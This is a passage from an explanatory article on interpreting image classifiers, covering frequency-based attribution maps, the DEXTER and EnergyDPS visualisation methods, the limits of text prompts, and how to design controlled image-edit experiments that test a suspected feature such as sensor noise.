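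The best balance was 0.1 for one vision transformer, 0.8 for another, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the three CNNs. Yavari and colleagues suggest that the best balance may indicate which frequency band is most informative about a given model's decisions. The variation between models is also a reason not to filter out the high frequencies of every network's gradient by default. But the balance that gives the best pixel map isn't necessarily the one the classifier relies on, and the final map doesn't show which band made a pixel bright.

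None of the three studies reports results for an image classifier with a planted blur, tint or noise pattern. The closest is a test by Liu and colleagues, who gave each class its own generated signal, added random noise and trained a small network without convolutions. Their method identified the right signal more than 90% of the time, even with a noise variance of 5. This shows that a frequency method can find a known wave-like feature, but in a much simpler setting than a photograph that also contains an object such as a dog.

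### Letting a generator draw the class

Class-score maximisation can show what a feature looks like only if the image prior allows images that contain the feature. A generator trained on photographs is a much more detailed prior than a hand-made penalty.

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for a text prompt instead of an image. BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, fills the gaps in a sentence. Stable Diffusion generates an image from that sentence, and the classifier assigns the image a probability for the target class. The gradient of the log-probability passes back through the classifier and the image generator to a few adjustable vectors at BERT's input. Adjusting these vectors changes the words BERT fills in, while the weights of all the networks stay fixed.

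The gradient is often too weak to be useful by the time it has travelled this far. Carnemolla and colleagues therefore keep a record of which words have worked best on average and train the vectors to favour them. For 30 ImageNet classes, an average of 75 out of 100 images from the finished prompts activated the target class, compared with 12 without the record. A prompt with just the class name reached 65, so much of the success comes from naming the right object in the Stable Diffusion prompt. The search helped most for classes in which the network relied on incidental features, where it raised the figure from 43 to 63.

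To describe a bias, they generate 50 images for a class, have a vision-language model caption each one, and give the captions to another copy of the model, which writes a report. They tried this on classifiers that tell people aged 20 to 29 from people aged 50 to 59. In one training set, men were overrepresented among the younger people and women among the older people. Human raters gave the reports an average of 4.0 out of 5. However, the raters already knew about the biases, so their scores are better evidence that a report fits a known bias than that it would alert someone to an unknown one.

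Stronger evidence comes from a practical task. The words that DEXTER found helped to identify groups of photographs on which a classifier did badly, such as blond men or waterbirds on land. Retraining that took these groups into account gave an accuracy on the worst group of 91.3% for hair colour and 90.5% for birds, compared with 47.7% and 62.6% for ordinary training. The method can therefore find biases that are useful to know about, but gender and background are both easy to put into words, so these results don't show whether it can explain non-semantic features.

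In a survey, 100 people compared images from DEXTER, which restricts its prompts to words, with images from DiffExplainer, an earlier method that adjusts the prompt's vectors directly without forcing them to be words. Participants looked for similarities to the regions highlighted in real photographs. DEXTER did better for context and meaning, while DiffExplainer did better for shape, texture and colour. This would be expected if restricting the prompt to words loses visual detail, although the methods also differ in other ways.

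### What a prompt can't say

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, make this criticism precise. They want images that activate a unit strongly on average but otherwise stay as close as possible to natural photographs. If $p(x)$ is the probability of an image among natural photographs and $s(x)$ is the unit's response, the best choice is

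$$q(x) \propto p(x) \, e^{\beta s(x)},$$

where $\beta$ controls how much the response counts. Suppose 10% of photographs are grainy and the unit responds to them with 1, while it responds to the clean 90% with 0. With $\beta$ at 2.2, the grainy photographs become about nine times as likely relative to the clean ones, so half of the resulting images have grain.

A method that searches for prompts can only find collections of images that some prompt produces. If no prompt produces the best collection, the method returns one that departs further from natural photographs or activates the unit less. Zhou, Luo and colleagues call this a prompt information bottleneck. DEXTER passes information through words a second time, because the model that writes its reports receives only captions. A caption that mentions a woman outdoors may leave out a slight green tint.

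Their own method, EnergyDPS, guides image generation with gradients instead of a prompt. At each step of the diffusion process, it estimates the finished image, computes the gradient of the unit's response and pushes the image slightly in that direction. They tested it on 100 features from DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model. A second network extracted these features by breaking one layer's responses into parts that are easier to interpret.

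Four people and two AI models rated how clearly each set of four images showed a shared concept, without knowing which method had made them. On a scale of 1 to 4, the people gave EnergyDPS 2.9. They gave about 1.9 to both DiffExplainer and MACO, a recent version of feature visualisation. Images from all three methods activated the features to a similar degree. But the raters judged whether the images had a clear meaning, and nobody checked whether the raters' descriptions could predict the features' responses to new photographs. The study also tested internal features, not class scores, and Zhou, Luo and colleagues note that prompts can work for outputs even when they fail for internal features.

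In another experiment, they kept one feature's response at about 16 to 18 while steering the images increasingly towards a fixed text, and the content of the images changed completely. They use this to argue against adding text guidance. It also means that a high response alone doesn't determine what the picture looks like, so much of the picture comes from the generator.

DEXTER could show a feature that has no name only by accident, if a word such as "vintage" also produced the right grain or tint. Someone would then have to notice the grain in the images, because DEXTER's report would probably be about old photographs. EnergyDPS could in principle produce an unnamed texture directly, and people could recognise it across several images without having a word for it.

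Both have trouble with a feature that the generator never reproduces. In the formula above, if $p(x)$ is zero for an image, no value of $\beta$ makes it appear. In a real diffusion model, a strong gradient might introduce an unusual pattern, but later denoising steps would tend to remove it. Zhou, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a prior based on natural images may miss evidence that the classifier uses but that doesn't look natural.

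Fine noise is especially hard to visualise because image generators add their own, as Livne and colleagues showed. So if a classifier relies on the sensor noise of a particular camera, a diffusion model may draw a convincing scene with the wrong noise. The picture would look better than one made with a total-variation penalty, but neither would contain the camera's noise.

### Turning a suspicion into an experiment

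The solar panels are a good case for the remaining step, which is to test the explanation by changing the images. The wavelet map suggests that the classifier relies on fine noise. If it does, removing the noise from images in which the classifier finds a panel should lower the panel score, and adding the same kind of noise to clean images should raise it.

1. State the feature, the class and the expected direction of the effect before editing anything.
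2. Collect new photographs. The pair that suggested the idea can't also serve as independent evidence for it.
3. Make copies of each photograph with the feature removed or added at several strengths, and leave everything else as similar as possible.
4. Run the classifier on every copy and record the class scores as well as the final answers.
5. Repeat this with control edits that are equally large but don't target the feature.

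It's best to measure the difference between two class scores, such as "panel" minus "no panel", so that anything that raises both equally cancels out. If $D(x)$ is this difference, $x'$ is the edited photograph and $x''$ is the control, the effect of interest is

$$\text{effect} = \big(\overline{D(x') - D(x)}\big) - \big(\overline{D(x'') - D(x)}\big),$$

where the bars denote averages over photographs. To take invented numbers, suppose that filtering out the noise lowers $D$ by 3 and the control edit lowers it by 1. About 2 points of the drop would then belong to the noise itself, provided the control is a fair match.

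Most of the effort goes into finding a fairly matched control. A simple control removes random waves, but this can be misleading. In the error-correction test by Liu and colleagues, their method looked about eight times as effective as removing random waves, but it had no clear advantage over removing the strongest ones. The table lists some common edits, what else they change, and a control for each.

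| Suspected feature | Edit | What else changes | Possible control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine noise | Remove the highest frequencies | Edges become softer | Remove equal energy from another band |
| Sharpness | Blur the photograph | Fine texture disappears | Smooth surfaces but spare the edges |
| Hue | Shift all hues by a fixed angle | Bananas and skies look wrong | Shift by the same angle the other way |
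| Surface texture | Smooth surfaces but spare the edges | Some shape goes too | Bend the image and keep the texture |
| Style | Apply style transfer | Colour and pieces of contour change | Apply a different style equally strongly |

These controls are imperfect, as the dispute over the cue-suppression experiments showed for texture and shape. Editing in both directions helps. If the classifier misses panels after the noise is removed, the cause might be softer edges. But if adding noise to the cleaned image makes the classifier find the panel again, softer edges can't explain the second result. Noise from photographs without panels would be best, since it can't carry traces of a panel.

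Control networks help here too. Suppose an otherwise identical classifier is trained on images in which noise was equally common with and without panels. If it shows the same effect, the effect probably reflects a general sensitivity to filtered images. If the edit doesn't change the output of a network known to use noise, the edit is faulty.

An experiment like this directly meets the standard of prediction, at least for the kinds of photographs and edit strengths it covers. It also provides a name for the feature if the edit has one. It can work for a feature without a name too, as when Livne and colleagues transplanted the high frequencies of one image into another. Restricting the edit to one part of the image at a time would also show where the feature matters.

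DEXTER includes a partial version of this step. Carnemolla and colleagues added the most prominent cue from each written report to the prompt and found that the new images activated the class more strongly. This supports the report, but Stable Diffusion draws a new scene each time the prompt changes, so other parts of the image may have changed along with the cue. Editing a real photograph would isolate the cue's effect better.

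### Deciding what to edit

The procedure needs a hypothesis because each edit tests only the property it changes. A classifier that passes a blur test may still rely on hue. The number of combinations also grows quickly, since ten properties that can each be present or absent give 1,024 versions of every photograph.

The gradient can help shorten the list, because one backward pass is enough to estimate the effects of any number of small edits, including tints, blurs and changes in contrast. For the alternating ring, the estimated drop in the texture score from a 10% reduction in contrast is 1.6, and the actual drop is 1.52. For a complete loss of contrast, the estimated drop is 16, twice the actual drop of 8.

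The estimates can help in choosing which edits to try first, but only from a list someone has already written, and an edit with a low estimate may still change the score a lot. For the uniform grey ring, the derivative of the "blurred" score is zero for every edit on the list, but adding full stripes would lower that score from 8 to 0.
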